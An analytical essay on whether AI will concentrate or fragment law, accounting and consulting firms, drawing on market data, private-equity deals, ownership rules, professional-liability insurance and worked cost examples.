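AI may matter more to these firms' lead in the future than it has so far. Kirkland is reportedly spending about $500m over three to four years on AI that it will own, with 180 technologists studying how 250 of its lawyers work. This is the kind of codification Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, in which a firm's management acquires what its partners know. The project costs about $125,000 for each of Kirkland's roughly 4,000 lawyers, and a firm of 200 would have to spend $2.5m per lawyer to match it. Whether a smaller firm needs to do so depends on how much better Kirkland's system is than one anybody can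 rent, and no results are public.

### A large firm that broke up

Weil, Gotshal & Manges was a law firm with revenue above $2bn a year. Its partners voted by 97% in November 2026 to dissolve it, after nearly 50 partners had left that year with an estimated $500m or more of business, according to *Weil Gotshal partners vote to dissolve firm* (Li, 2026). *Wall Street law firm that handled Enron, Lehman Brothers bankruptcies* (Betz, 2026) attributes the closure to those departures and to failed merger talks. Neither article gives AI as a cause.

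In terms of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, Weil's partners could realise most of the value of their work without the firm. A firm that had codified its partners' knowledge might have kept more of that value when they left, though clients who follow a particular lawyer would probably have gone anyway. Few of Weil's lawyers seem to have gone solo. LawFuel's *Weil Gotshal Wind-Down* (2026) tracks moves to Gibson Dunn, Kirkland and Skadden, so Weil's breakup has mostly enlarged other large firms.

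The collapse also sent other firms looking for merger partners. *After Weil Gotshal's collapse, law firm merger interest heats up* (Li, 2026) quotes Jeff Grossman, a merger consultant, as saying that many firms had paused talks earlier in the year, partly to see how AI would change law firms. Kent Zimmermann, another consultant, says firms now want scale for reasons that include bigger balance sheets and more money for talent and technology, but nobody has measured how much technology matters. Lisa Smith, a third consultant, thinks demand was already strong and that Weil's collapse only added urgency. All three advise firms on strategy or mergers, and gain when firms decide they need a merger.

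### Work that clients keep for themselves

While the top firms' profits rose, many clients were sending less work to outside firms. In a 2025 survey by Harbor, a consultancy that serves legal departments, 65% of corporate legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had fallen from 58% to 37%. Roberts and Wilkins describe the combination of these figures and record profits as a paradox.

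Both can be true if clients do the cheaper work themselves and pay more for the rest. Suppose a company buys 600 hours of specialist advice from an elite firm at $1,200 an hour and 400 hours of routine work from a mid-sized firm at $500 an hour, for a total of $920,000. If it then does half the routine work itself and the elite firm raises its rate by 15%, the company spends $928,000 for 200 fewer hours. The elite firm's income rises from $720,000 to $828,000, while the mid-sized firm's falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

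In this example, the middle of the market shrinks without any merger. The survey doesn't report how much work departments kept in-house or what kind, so it is unclear how often this happens. It also doesn't establish that AI was the reason. Harbor found that 85% of departments had dedicated AI staff or committees, but that doesn't show they were using AI for legal work. Companies have also been building legal departments for decades to avoid law firms' rates, which are rising fast, and AI makes it cheaper to keep work in-house.

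### Routine work at fixed prices

A newer group of firms uses AI to do routine legal work and charges by the task. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI. The firm helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000, and charges £2 for a first reminder letter. The client approves each step, and named solicitors are accountable for the work. In the United States, lawyers and AI at the start-up Crosby review commercial contracts for a price per document.

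Some of this is work that no firm was doing. A plumber who is owed £600 would rarely hire a solicitor at £200 an hour, since three hours' work would cost as much as the debt. The main alternative to using Garfield for such a claim is to drop it. Contract review is different, because companies already pay law firms for it or give it to their own staff.

Eric Dodson Greenberg, general counsel of Cox Media Group, predicts in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* (2026) that AI-enabled firms will take the high-volume work, while elite firms and small boutiques keep the work that depends on judgment. He expects mid-sized firms without a famous name or good technology to lose business to both groups. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on mid-sized firms, and as a buyer of legal services he would benefit from cheaper firms. He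 concedes that the AI-enabled firms are largely unproven at scale.

He also points out that some mid-sized firms could do well because they never relied on large numbers of associates. Firms with fewer juniors per partner have less to lose when hourly work gets faster. In the invented firm with $250-an-hour juniors, halving the juniors' billable hours cost a partner with eight of them $1.6m and a partner with two $400,000.

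Law360's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* describes Pierson Ferdinand, which Michael Pierson and Joel Ferdinand founded with no associates. The firm has a leverage of zero, but it isn't a collection of solo operators, since its partners share a name, insurance and clients. It opened in January 2024 with about 130 partners, many of them from FisherBroyles, which had run without associates since 2002. AI can't have prompted this structure, which is twenty years older than ChatGPT, but AI may make it suitable for larger cases, which used to need associates to read the documents.

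### Are mergers and small firms one process?

Jeff Zindani, who runs a business that brokers the sale of law firms, argues in *The UK legal market is polarising* (Legal Futures, 2026) that mergers and a boom in specialist boutiques are part of the same process. He says the middle of the market is disappearing because large groups buy regional firms to gain scale, while cloud software and flexible working make it cheaper for specialists to leave and set up on their own. His article is addressed to owners who might sell, and encourages them to think their specialism is worth more than they suppose.

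If he is right, the numbers of large and small firms should both be rising, with fewer firms in between. The SRA's counts allow a partial test. Legal Futures' *Consolidation laid bare as number of law firms falls below 9,000* gives the totals for July 2010 and for roughly fifteen years later, and the last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Law firms in England and Wales | July 2010 | About 15 years later | Change |
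|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 10,885 | 8,987 | −17% |
| Sole practitioners | 4,030 | 1,367 | −66% |
| All other firms | 6,855 | 7,620 | +11% |

The number of sole practitioners fell by more than the total number of firms, while the number of other firms, taken together, rose. This makes a boom in the smallest practices seem unlikely, though the count of sole practitioners misses some of them. As in accountancy, a solicitor who works alone through a limited company doesn't count as a sole practitioner. Others have joined fee-share firms, where solicitors run their own practices, keep a large part of their fees and get insurance and back-office support from the firm. If 200 sole practitioners join one fee-share firm, the number of registered firms falls by 200, even though those solicitors work much as before.

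The number of law firms has fallen faster since 2020, by about 210 a year up to 2025 compared with about 80 a year between 2010 and 2020. These rates use the December 2020 figure of 10,056 firms from Today's Conveyancer, which also reports that the number of practising solicitors grew by 20,000 between 2020 and 2025. The SRA now counts 176,440 in its *Population of solicitors in England and Wales*. More solicitors and fewer firms suggests larger firms, but many solicitors work for companies or the government rather than for law firms.

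Mergers explain only part of the closures. The SRA's *Breakdown of firm closures by reason* counts 518 in the year to April 2026, including mergers, splits and changes of legal status. Zindani puts the number of law firm deals completed in 2025 at more than 160, which would account for under a third of closures if each deal removed one firm. If the number of firms kept falling by about 210 a year, about 300 must have opened. This rough estimate fits Zindani's view that people are still founding firms, though some of the 300 would be old practices that had changed their legal form.

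The counts don't sort firms by size or revenue, so they can't show whether mid-sized firms are disappearing. Evidence from one field, private client work such as wills and estates, points to fewer and larger firms. That market reached £3.2bn in 2026, while the number of law firms in it fell by 12% over five years, according to Legal Futures' *Private client market report* (2026).

Small firms report better results in surveys. *Small law firms are growing with more confidence* (Legal Futures, 2026) cites research by LexisNexis, which sells legal databases and AI tools, in which 62% of small firms had grown compared with three to four years earlier and 4% had declined. Firms that closed in the meantime could not answer. For example, if 20 of 100 small firms had closed and 50 had grown, about 62% of the survivors would have grown, but only 50% of the original group.

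The SRA has proposed barring solicitors who run sole practices from holding the compliance role themselves once turnover passes £600,000. In Legal Futures' *Regulate sole practices on evidence, not turnover* (2026), a sole practitioner calls this a ceiling on growth. The limit would most affect solicitors who use AI well. A solicitor who bills 1,500 hours at £300 earns £450,000. If she charges fixed prices and AI lets her do 50% more work, she reaches £675,000 and would need someone else to take on the compliance role.

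The counts support Zindani on consolidation, but they do not prove a boom in boutiques and provide no evidence about mid-sized firms. AI had little to do with most of the change, since the two-thirds fall in sole practitioners did not happen in just the three years after ChatGPT.

### Who may own a law firm

American and English firms face different ownership rules, which help determine which firms investors can combine. In the United States, Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which states use as a template, bars nonlawyers from owning or controlling law firms and lawyers from sharing legal fees with them. The rule is meant to keep lawyers' advice independent of investors' interests. It also means a law firm can't sell shares to pay for technology, so it relies on its partners' money and bank loans.

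Arizona dropped its version of the rule in 2021 and now licenses "alternative business structures", law firms that non-lawyers may own. KPMG got a licence in 2025, becoming the first of the Big Four to open an American law firm. An Arizona licence doesn't override other states' rules, so it is an imperfect route to a national practice.

England and Wales went further and earlier, with a 2007 law that allowed outside ownership of law firms. The SRA has licensed such firms since 2012. Private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, can therefore buy English law firms outright. Adeptio Law Group, which is backed by private equity, made its second purchase of 2026 in July as part of a plan to build one of the largest regional groups in the Midlands, according to LawFuel's *UK Law News* (2026).

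Zindani counts about 14 English deals involving private equity in 2025, under 9% of the 160 or more that took place. A market report that Today's Conveyancer summarises puts the share at 31%, up from 25% in 2024. The 31% includes purchases by law firms that already had private equity backing, while Zindani's figure probably covers only new investments. On either count, most English mergers took place without private equity. Looser ownership rules alone have not produced a few dominant firms in more than a decade.

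American investors get around the ban on owning law firms by dividing a firm in two. The lawyers keep the legal practice, and a management services organisation (MSO), which investors may own, takes over the marketing, software, offices and support staff. The law firm pays the MSO a fee. In January 2026 Orion Legal MSO, backed by the private equity firm Uplift Investors, announced a deal of this kind with Dudley DeBosier Injury Lawyers. Chin Pandya of the investment bank Houlihan Lokey told Mergers & Acquisitions that it was one of the first publicised deals to give investors control through an MSO, and that more would follow. Investment banks earn fees on such deals, so he has an interest in predicting more of them.

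The MSO structure affects who benefits from AI. Because of the ban on sharing legal fees, an MSO normally charges a fixed sum or its costs plus a margin, rather than a percentage of those fees. Suppose a law firm collects $20m in fees and pays its lawyers $9m and its MSO $8m, leaving $3m for the partners. If the MSO spends $5m on its services, its investors also make $3m. If AI then saves the MSO $1m on answering calls and processing documents, the investors keep the savings under a fixed fee. If AI instead saves the law firm $1m on associates' salaries, the partners keep it, at least until the two sides renegotiate. Investors therefore have most reason to automate support work and to move as much work as possible from the law firm into the MSO.

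Management services organizations (MSOs) suit injury firms because these firms advertise heavily and handle thousands of similar claims, and both cost less per case as a firm grows. Investors have little to buy in a firm whose value lies in a few famous trial lawyers. An MSO boom, if it comes, would therefore consolidate consumer law first. Its immediate cause is investors' search for a new market, and AI adds to the savings they hope to make.

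### Investors in accounting firms

Accounting has a similar but narrower rule. Certified public accountants (CPAs) must own a majority of any American firm that does audits and similar work, as O'Bannon (2026) explains in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*. The rule doesn't cover tax or consulting, so an investor-owned firm splits into a CPA-owned company that signs the audits and an investor-owned company that does everything else. The second company usually employs most of the staff and lends them to the first.

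The separation is meant to protect an auditor's independence, which an investor can threaten. A fund that owns an accounting group may also own companies that need an audit, or a company may invest in the group that audits it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the profession's ethics code, has been considering a ban on such investments by audited companies, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. In November 2026 it put its wider guidance on investor-backed firms out for comment again.

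Independence rules probably also explain why investors have bought into accounting firms smaller than the Big Four. Each of the four audits so many companies that a large fund would struggle to own a stake without creating conflicts. A third of the largest US accounting firms sold themselves to private equity or took its investment within three years, according to KPMG's *Professional Services Industry Update Spring 2025* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. Citrin Cooperman has done so twice, with New Mountain Capital selling it to Blackstone in 2025.

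The investment bank Capstone Partners counted a record 194 mergers and acquisitions of accounting firms in 2025, 26% more than in 2024 (reported in Bramwell (2026), *Accounting Firm M&A Had a Record 2025*). WICPA's *Accounting firm M&A had a record 2025, report finds* (2026) adds that the bank had counted another 62 by its July report, 14.8% more than a year earlier. The United States has more than 40,000 CPA firms, so the 194 deals amount to less than 0.5% of that number.

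CPA Trendlines' *PE Deal Tracker Update* (2026) lists deals backed by private equity, including those for wealth managers and property-tax consultants. It gives totals for 2025 of 86, 104 and 180 in different places. The upward trend is more reliable than the totals, because the number of deals has risen each year since 2023 in every version of the figures. About 35% of deals with a revenue estimate involved firms with revenue between $20m and $75m, so mid-sized firms make up a much larger share of these deals than of all firms.

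More than 50 investors have made such deals since 2024, and the three most active account for only 23% of the deals in the tracker. The deals have also created stronger rivals to the largest firms. Baker Tilly, which had taken private equity money, merged with Moss Adams in 2025 to become the sixth-largest accounting firm in the country. A few more mergers like that would leave fewer mid-sized firms but reduce the Big Four's share of the market.

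### Retiring owners, cheap money and AI

Many firms are sold because partners are retiring. In a traditional partnership the younger partners buy out the older ones, usually over several years and from the firm's future income. Suppose a firm has four partners who each earn $500,000, and two retire with a claim to $2m each over ten years. The remaining two each owe $200,000 a year, or 40% of what they used to earn. If nobody younger wants to take on those payments, the firm can sell to an investor who pays the retiring partners at once.

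MarshBerry's *Accounting & Tax M&A* argues that private equity and repeat buyers now drive the market, rather than one-off local successions. MarshBerry advises on such deals. Its claim is about buyers, and a retiring owner can also sell to a repeat buyer. CPA Trendlines lists one practice with two partners and eight staff that joined a group backed by Alpine Investors in February 2026. Neither source gives the sellers' ages or reasons, so it is unknown how many sales are due to succession and how many to investors' money. AI could be making succession harder if young accountants hesitate to promise ten years of payments from income that AI may reduce, but there are no data to test this.

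Some buyers do put AI at the centre of their plans. Crete Professionals Alliance, backed by the venture capital firms Thrive and Bessemer, said in 2025 that it would spend more than $500m on accounting firms over two years and install AI tools in them. Investors buy firms instead of selling them software because the owner keeps most of the saving. If an accounting firm pays $10,000 a year for a program that saves it $100,000 in staff time, the software supplier earns $10,000 and the firm's owner keeps the other $90,000, until competition pushes down the fees the firm charges clients.

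Roll-ups can also be profitable without AI, because investors pay more per dollar of profit for larger firms. An investor might buy ten firms, each with $10m of revenue and $2m of profit, at five times profit, or $100m in total. The combined group, with $20m of profit, might sell for ten times profit, or $200m, even if nobody in it works differently. If AI then raised the group's profit from 20% to 25% of revenue, the price would rise to $250m. Of the $150m gain, $100m would come from size and $50m from AI.

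Investors and their advisers tend to describe the two gains as one. *Private Equity M and A and the New Shape of Accounting*, from the investment bank William Blair, reports that larger firms, particularly those with private equity money, use acquisitions to bring in new technology and talent. CPA Trendlines is more careful and considers the returns untested. A proper test would compare staff hours per tax return or audit in a bought firm, before and after the firm adopted AI, with those in similar independent firms. No buyer has published these figures.

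There is even less evidence on very small specialist practices. Aprio, a large investor-backed firm, bought a nine-person team that specialises in state and local tax in January 2026, so a small group with one specialism can be valuable. However, a list of acquisitions leaves out practices that stayed independent and prospered. Neither the UK count of sole practitioners in accountancy nor the American count of businesses without employees has surged.

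### Consulting

Consultancies need no licence, so outside investors can buy them freely. There is also no register of consultancies, so the best evidence is the largest firms' own figures. McKinsey's staff fell from about 45,000 at the end of 2023 to about 40,000 by the middle of 2025. PwC, which also does audit and tax, had about 364,000 staff in June 2025, some 5,600 fewer than a year earlier, while its revenue rose from $55.4bn to $56.9bn. Its revenue per employee therefore rose by about 4%, roughly what inflation and wage growth alone would produce.

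Roberts and Wilkins note that EY and the big consulting firms are also cutting their graduate intake by double-digit percentages, while at least 15 of the top 100 American law firms are paying first-year law students up to $50,000 to commit to them early. AI does junior research and drafting in both professions, so it can't fully explain why they are recruiting differently. Law firms had record demand in 2026, while consultancies met weaker demand after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

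Lower staff turnover can also cut hiring sharply. A consultancy of 10,000 that loses 15% of its people a year needs 1,500 recruits to stay the same size. If the rate drops to 10% because other jobs are scarce, it needs 1,000. Graduate intake falls by a third, although the firm does the same work in the same way.

Lower federal spending on consultants also led to job cuts. Booz Allen Hamilton, which works mostly for the US government, announced in May 2025 that it would cut about 2,500 jobs, roughly 7% of its staff. These cuts happened before AI agents could do much of the work. AI's effect on consulting jobs is more likely to appear in figures from 2026 onwards, and will be clearest if firms keep growing while employing fewer junior staff.

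Former leaders of EY and PwC in the UK set up a boutique, Unity Advisory, in 2025 with up to $300m from the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. It promises to use AI heavily and does no audits. Avoiding audits may matter as much as using AI, because independence rules restrict what the Big Four can sell to companies they audit. This advantage is older than generative AI. It may also help to explain why non-audit income grew faster in 2024 at the UK firms just below the Big Four, which audit fewer large companies.

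Unity has $300m in backing, so it is hardly a solo operator. Successful small consultancies don't always stay independent either. JGH Consulting, an Atlanta firm with estimated revenue of $10.5m that advises on company sales, merged in January 2026 with a CPA firm and an insurance agency under the private equity firm Madison Dearborn. New boutiques are evidence of fragmentation and sales of boutiques are evidence of concentration, but nobody knows which happens more often because there is no register of them.

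## Which forces grow stronger as AI becomes more capable

Most of the AI that law, accounting and consulting firms have used since 2025 has advised people or drafted for them. When autonomous AI carries out whole assignments instead, labour becomes a small part of the cost of a job. Firm size then depends more on what else clients pay for, such as having someone to hold responsible if the work is wrong. A solo operator can compete if she can buy those things one job at a time, but if only a large organisation can supply them, lower labour costs will help large firms.

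### The costs that remain when labour is cheap

The largest of these forces is probably assurance cost, the cost of checking work, insuring it and showing clients that it can be trusted. In an invented example, AI has cut the labour in a job to $500, and assurance costs a practice $500,000 a year however many jobs it does. A solo operator who does 500 jobs a year pays $1,000 a job for assurance, and a firm that does 10,000 pays $50. Their total costs per job are $1,500 and $550. Even if the solo operator charged nothing for her time, her assurance cost per job would be nearly twice the firm's total cost.

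If somebody sells assurance for $100 a job, a solo operator's total cost falls to $600 a job. For any practice that does fewer than 5,000 jobs a year, including many mid-sized firms, renting is then cheaper than spending $500,000 a year on its own assurance. A firm with 2,000 jobs pays $250 a job for its own assurance, or $750 in total, so it would also save by renting. But it would then have the same $600 cost as the solo operator and lose the advantage of its size, while the largest firm would still be cheaper than both. Rented assurance could therefore shrink the middle of the market.

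The $50 that separates renting from the largest firm's cost looks trivial, but it matters more as labour gets cheaper.

| Labour per job | Solo operator with her own assurance | Solo operator renting assurance | Firm with 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1,500 | $600 | $550 |
| $50 | $1,050 | $150 | $100 |
| $5 | $1,005 | $105 | $55 |

The solo operator who rents assurance is 9% more expensive than the large firm in the first row of the table, 50% in the second and 91% in the third. The table holds the number of jobs constant. If she used the time she saved to do 5,000 jobs with $50 of labour in each, providing her own assurance would cost $100 a job, the same as renting it, but she would have to find ten times as many clients.

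Less of the cost is fixed than the example implies. Insurers commonly base a law firm's premium on its headcount and field of law, so solo lawyers already buy most of their cover in small amounts. The fixed costs include testing an AI system, writing rules for how people must check its work, and answering a large client's questions about data security.

### Access to AI

The newest American figures on AI use, released by the Census Bureau on 22 October 2026, give the share of businesses that had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) turns them into averages of six successive surveys.

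| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with 5 to 19 employees, though the difference may be sampling error. They seem to have started catching up only recently. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI, and found no significant growth since December among firms with fewer than 20. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and mid-sized firms lagged in every European country it examined for 2021 to 2025.

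Professional firms use AI more than most. A Federal Reserve note, as summarised by TechInformed, puts adoption in professional services at about 33%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census supplement and reports that adoption among very large firms in professional services, information and finance was already 50% to 60% last winter.

The Census survey covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out solo operators. JPMorganChase found that small businesses with employees adopted AI at nearly twice the rate of those without. It also found that 10% of firms founded in 2025 had adopted AI within six months, while the 2019 cohort took more than six years to reach that level. Much of this difference arose because ChatGPT did not exist for the 2019 cohort's first three years. The finding that recent adopters started with cheap entry-level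 services is more useful for small practices.

Adoption rates by firm also exaggerate the advantage of size, because a firm counts as an adopter if even one person there uses AI. If every worker had an independent 5% chance of using AI, 5% of one-person businesses would count, compared with 64% of firms with 20 people (1 − 0.95²⁰). Figures on how heavily firms use AI are more informative. In June 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics found that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. Among the businesses using AI, 17% of the smallest described their use as extensive, compared with 9% of the largest. Extensive users therefore made up about 4.8% of all the smallest businesses and 4.4% of all the largest. The question was new, and large businesses were more often unsure of the answer, so these two shares are best treated as equal.

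Payment records suggest that large firms are still adopting AI faster than small ones. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in an index by the payments company Ramp were paying for AI in September 2026, and adoption was spreading fastest among large and mid-sized ones. The index leaves out free tools and doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI.

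Autonomous AI probably makes access a weaker force than these gaps suggest, judging by how suppliers charge. A practice that rents agents pays roughly in proportion to the work they do, which suits a solo operator. If the computing for a job costs her $50 and a large firm negotiates a 40% discount, the firm saves $20 a job, far less than the $950 difference between them when each provides its own assurance. Access would become a strong force for concentration if suppliers kept their best models for their largest customers, which would be visible in their price lists and contracts.

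### Custom systems against rented models

A large firm can also build AI that small practices can't rent, as Kirkland & Ellis is doing with its $500m project. The firm's lead depends on how quickly general models catch up, and they have caught up fast in professional work. BCG, itself a large consultancy, surveyed 300 finance, law, tax and accounting professionals who use AI at work. In December 2024, specialised tools were 24 percentage points ahead of general-purpose ones, measured by how much rework their output needed. A year later, general-purpose tools were 9 points ahead on output that needed no rework. Lawyers still rated specialised tools relatively higher than accountants and finance staff did. These are users' impressions, not blind comparisons, but a swing that large in one year probably reflects a real shift.

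The value of building a system in-house depends on how long the investment lasts. Kirkland's lead would cost about $31,000 per lawyer a year if its system stayed ahead of anything on the market for four years, and about $125,000 if it stayed ahead for only one. However, BCG's results concern products that information companies sell, and a law firm can build its system so that the underlying model can be replaced whenever a better one appears, as BCG recommends. The firm would then lose little when general models improve, and would keep the connections to its own files.

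A firm's custom software will probably lose value as AI improves, particularly when AI can write a replacement cheaply. A fair test of this would give the same legal matters to Kirkland's system and the best rented one, have graders score the work without knowing which system produced it, and repeat the comparison after each new generation of models.

### Private data from past work

A large firm's old files may keep their value for longer. BCG considers data that AI companies can't copy to be information companies' lasting advantage, and the share of professionals who named the need for better data as a top barrier to using AI rose from 19% to 28% in a year. But much of this data is for sale. In information companies' earnings calls for late 2025, BCG counted at least five partnerships with AI companies that let customers reach specialised data through a general chatbot. A solo operator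 can therefore pay for access to case law and tax commentary, but not to the settlement terms in a large firm's files.

The value of such records depends on how many a firm has and how common the work is. Suppose settlements in one type of injury claim have a standard deviation of $40,000. The typical error in an average estimated from n past cases is

$40,000 / √n

A solo lawyer who uses 25 past cases to estimate the value of a $100,000 claim will be off by about $8,000, and a firm with 2,500 cases by about $800. That difference matters in a negotiation. A firm with 250,000 cases would be off by only $80, and no client would notice that improvement. The advantage of more data therefore levels off in common work and lasts longest in rare work, where a small practice may have no cases at all.

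As AI becomes more capable, some of a firm's private data becomes more valuable and some becomes less so. An agent can read thirty years of unsorted files, which makes old files more useful and fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about codifying what partners know. But a more capable model also needs fewer examples to draft an ordinary contract, so precedents lose value. The private data that keeps its value is probably information about prices, outcomes and how particular opponents behave.

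Confidentiality limits a large firm's data advantage, because a firm generally can't use one client's secrets to help another. Small practices could also pool anonymised results through a shared supplier. A hundred solo lawyers with 25 cases each would together have as many as a large firm with 2,500. The data advantage would weaken if such pools became common and clients' contracts stopped firms from reusing their files. If clients paid more for advice that drew on a firm's own records, that would be a sign that the advantage was growing.

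### What insurers offer small practices

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which lawyers call malpractice insurance, covers professionals against claims over their mistakes. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, insurance broker Sean Burke says the vast majority of law firms' policies contain no explicit AI exclusion. Underwriters have indicated they will cover claims involving AI if the firm used it appropriately. Burke takes appropriate use to mean human oversight, review and written protocols, and he expects firms without documented protocols to lose the best terms within 12 to 18 months.

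That condition adds little work while AI only advises, since the lawyer reads the draft anyway. It adds much more when agents do whole assignments. If a solo operator spends an hour reviewing each job and works 1,600 hours a year, she can do at most 1,600 jobs, however many her agents could finish. A large firm needs the same hour per job but can hire more reviewers. The condition therefore limits the size of a one-person practice but does not make its cost per job higher than a large firm's.

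Snape (2026) reports in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* that seven of 13 lawyers' insurers in a 2026 survey had received more AI-related claims over the past year. Snape also cites a report that the share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, so claims would probably have risen even if nobody had become more careless. The market was still stable, but underwriters wanted evidence that firms understood the risks. Soupel (2026) explains in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance* that accounting firms' insurers also increasingly consider AI use when they set premiums and terms.

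Insurance exclusions aimed at autonomous AI are the more serious threat to solo operators. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports that insurers have been adding absolute exclusions for claims arising from "autonomous decision-making systems" when policies renew, including E&O policies. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through E&O policies by November. Law firms could be the first to face tighter wording in professional policies, sources told Insurance Insider US for *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*.

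It is unclear how many professional policies contain such clauses. If they became standard, a large firm could pay ordinary claims from its own money, while a solo operator might lose her house over a single claim. That would give clients a strong reason to prefer the large firm for work done by AI agents.

Several insurers now sell separate AI cover to small businesses, but most of it is a poor fit for professionals. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* discusses a standard generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, introduced in January 2026. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, property damage and claims over advertising. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August and no replacement from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer.

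The insurer HSB designed a product to fill this gap, though the company sells only through other insurers. One of HSB's examples is a customer who slips on a floor made wet by an AI-controlled air conditioner. A lawyer whose agent misses a filing deadline needs a different policy. In November the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and mid-sized firms that covers AI agents in situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Whether the policy would pay for wrong professional advice depends on its wording.

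Klaimee, a start-up, comes closer to selling assurance by the unit. It says it can score, certify and insure an AI agent within 24 hours, including agents for law and accounting. It scans public data about the agent, asks 30 questions about how the business controls the agent, and runs more than 100 tests for problems such as leaked data, biased output and instructions hidden by an attacker. An agent could pass all these tests and still fail to warn a client about a tax deadline.

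### Certificates that come with the tool

Small practices can also subscribe to software that is already certified. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that covers data protection, limits on what an agent may do, resistance to attack and error prevention. Fieldguide, an audit platform that accounting firms subscribe to, obtained the certificate in 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). KPMG, one of the Big Four, obtained it for its own agent system and lists the legal AI company Harvey among the other holders. A three-person accounting firm that uses Fieldguide can therefore point to the same certificate as KPMG. KPMG has to pay to test its own system, while the small firm pays through its subscription.

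The certificate may be less reliable than it looks. Zeltser points out that AIUC, the company behind the standard, also runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that they make possible. He compares it with the credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business. That gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, but the incentive would be weaker if it passed most of the risk to other insurers.

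Professionals remain responsible for their work even when they use a certified tool, so the prices of errors and omissions (E&O) insurance renewals will be more informative than the number of certificates. Rented assurance would be winning if solo operators could insure agent-run work for about the same amount per job as large firms, while large firms would be winning if insurers offered solo operators only policies that exclude such work.

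### Reputation

A solo operator can't buy a reputation for each job, but she can join a group that shares a name and rely on the group's reputation. Beginners on Upwork similarly relied on the reputations of agencies that vouched for them.

AI narrows the gap in quality between a famous firm's documents and an ordinary practitioner's, but it also makes quality harder to judge from a document. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon mistakes surface. A bookkeeping error may surface within a month, so a client can try an unknown bookkeeper and leave if the work is poor. An error in a will may surface only after the client has died, so the client has more reason to pay for a well-known firm.

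Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, came under scrutiny over a court filing with more than 40 AI errors and false citations, Insurance Insider US reports. Its clients' response is a useful test of whether reputation protects elite firms even when their checking fails. If large companies move work to smaller firms that can document their checks, assurance has started to replace reputation.

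### How clients find advisers

Cheap labour helps a solo operator only if she can find more clients, and clients may increasingly start their search by asking an AI system. Maney (2026), in *Bad News for Not-Big-Five Accounting Firms*, argues that consolidation will make it much harder for smaller firms to appear in chatbots' answers. This is an opinion piece, but the argument is plausible because a language model that answers from memory tends to name the firms that appear most often in its training text, and those are usually large.

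Suppose 1,000 people, spread evenly across ten towns, need an accountant. If friends' recommendations lead everyone in each town to a different local firm, the Herfindahl index across the ten towns is 1,000. If everyone instead asks a chatbot that recommends the same three firms, and they divide evenly among those firms, the index is about 3,333. The chatbot's recommendations alone would make the market highly concentrated, even if the firms did not differ in cost or quality.

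An agent that searches before it answers could look up licences, read past judgments, ask twenty practices for quotes and find the one solicitor nearby who has handled a dispute over a shared driveway. As AI becomes more capable, it will probably rely more on this kind of search and less on remembered names. That should help small specialists, provided there are reliable records to search. Consulting has no public register, so famous names may keep their advantage longer there. Researchers could measure this by asking the main AI systems the same questions every few months and comparing the largest firms' share of recommendations with their share of revenue.

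### Which outcome is likelier for which work

The forces vary in strength by type of work, so AI could concentrate one part of a profession while fragmenting another. The outcomes in this table are inferred from the evidence on costs, insurance and clients, not measured.

| Kind of work | What matters most once labour is cheap | Likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as bookkeeping or reviewing standard contracts | Price | Clients do much of it themselves, and cheap high-volume firms do most of the rest |
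| High-stakes, such as auditing a listed company or advising on a large merger | Name, capital and insurance | A few large firms |
| Local, such as hearings in a county court | Being there and knowing the people | Solo operators and small firms |
| Licensed but modest, such as a small company's tax dispute | A licensed person's checking time and the price of cover | Solo operators if they can rent assurance, larger groups if they can't |

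The evidence for concentration is firmest in high-stakes work, because most of the large companies in GAO's survey said they would not consider an auditor outside the Big Four. Cheaper labour doesn't remove their reasons for avoiding smaller firms, and a small audit firm with excellent AI agents would still lack the money to survive a claim over a failed bank.

Local work is the hardest to scale, because a lawyer can attend only one hearing at a time. But AI can prepare the case from anywhere, so a national firm might do that part and hire a local lawyer for the hearing. The local lawyer would stay independent but earn a smaller share of the fee.

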